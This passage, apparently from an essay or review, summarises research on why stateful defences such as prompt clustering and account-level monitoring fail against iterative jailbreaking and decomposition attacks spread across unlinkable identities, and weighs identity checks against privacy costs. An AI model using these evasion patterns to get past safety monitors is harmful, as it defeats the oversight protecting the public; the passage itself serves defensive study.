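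Stateful defences have also had trouble with other attacks on language models. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar prompts won't stop repeated attempts to get past a model's safety filters. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies against harmful tasks spread across accounts that the service couldn't link. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests.

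Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for each new identity. Their conclusion supports Anthropic's use of payment records and identity checks, although their experiments didn't cover distillation. These measures also burden honest customers, who have to give up some privacy, and people who can't easily prove who they are.
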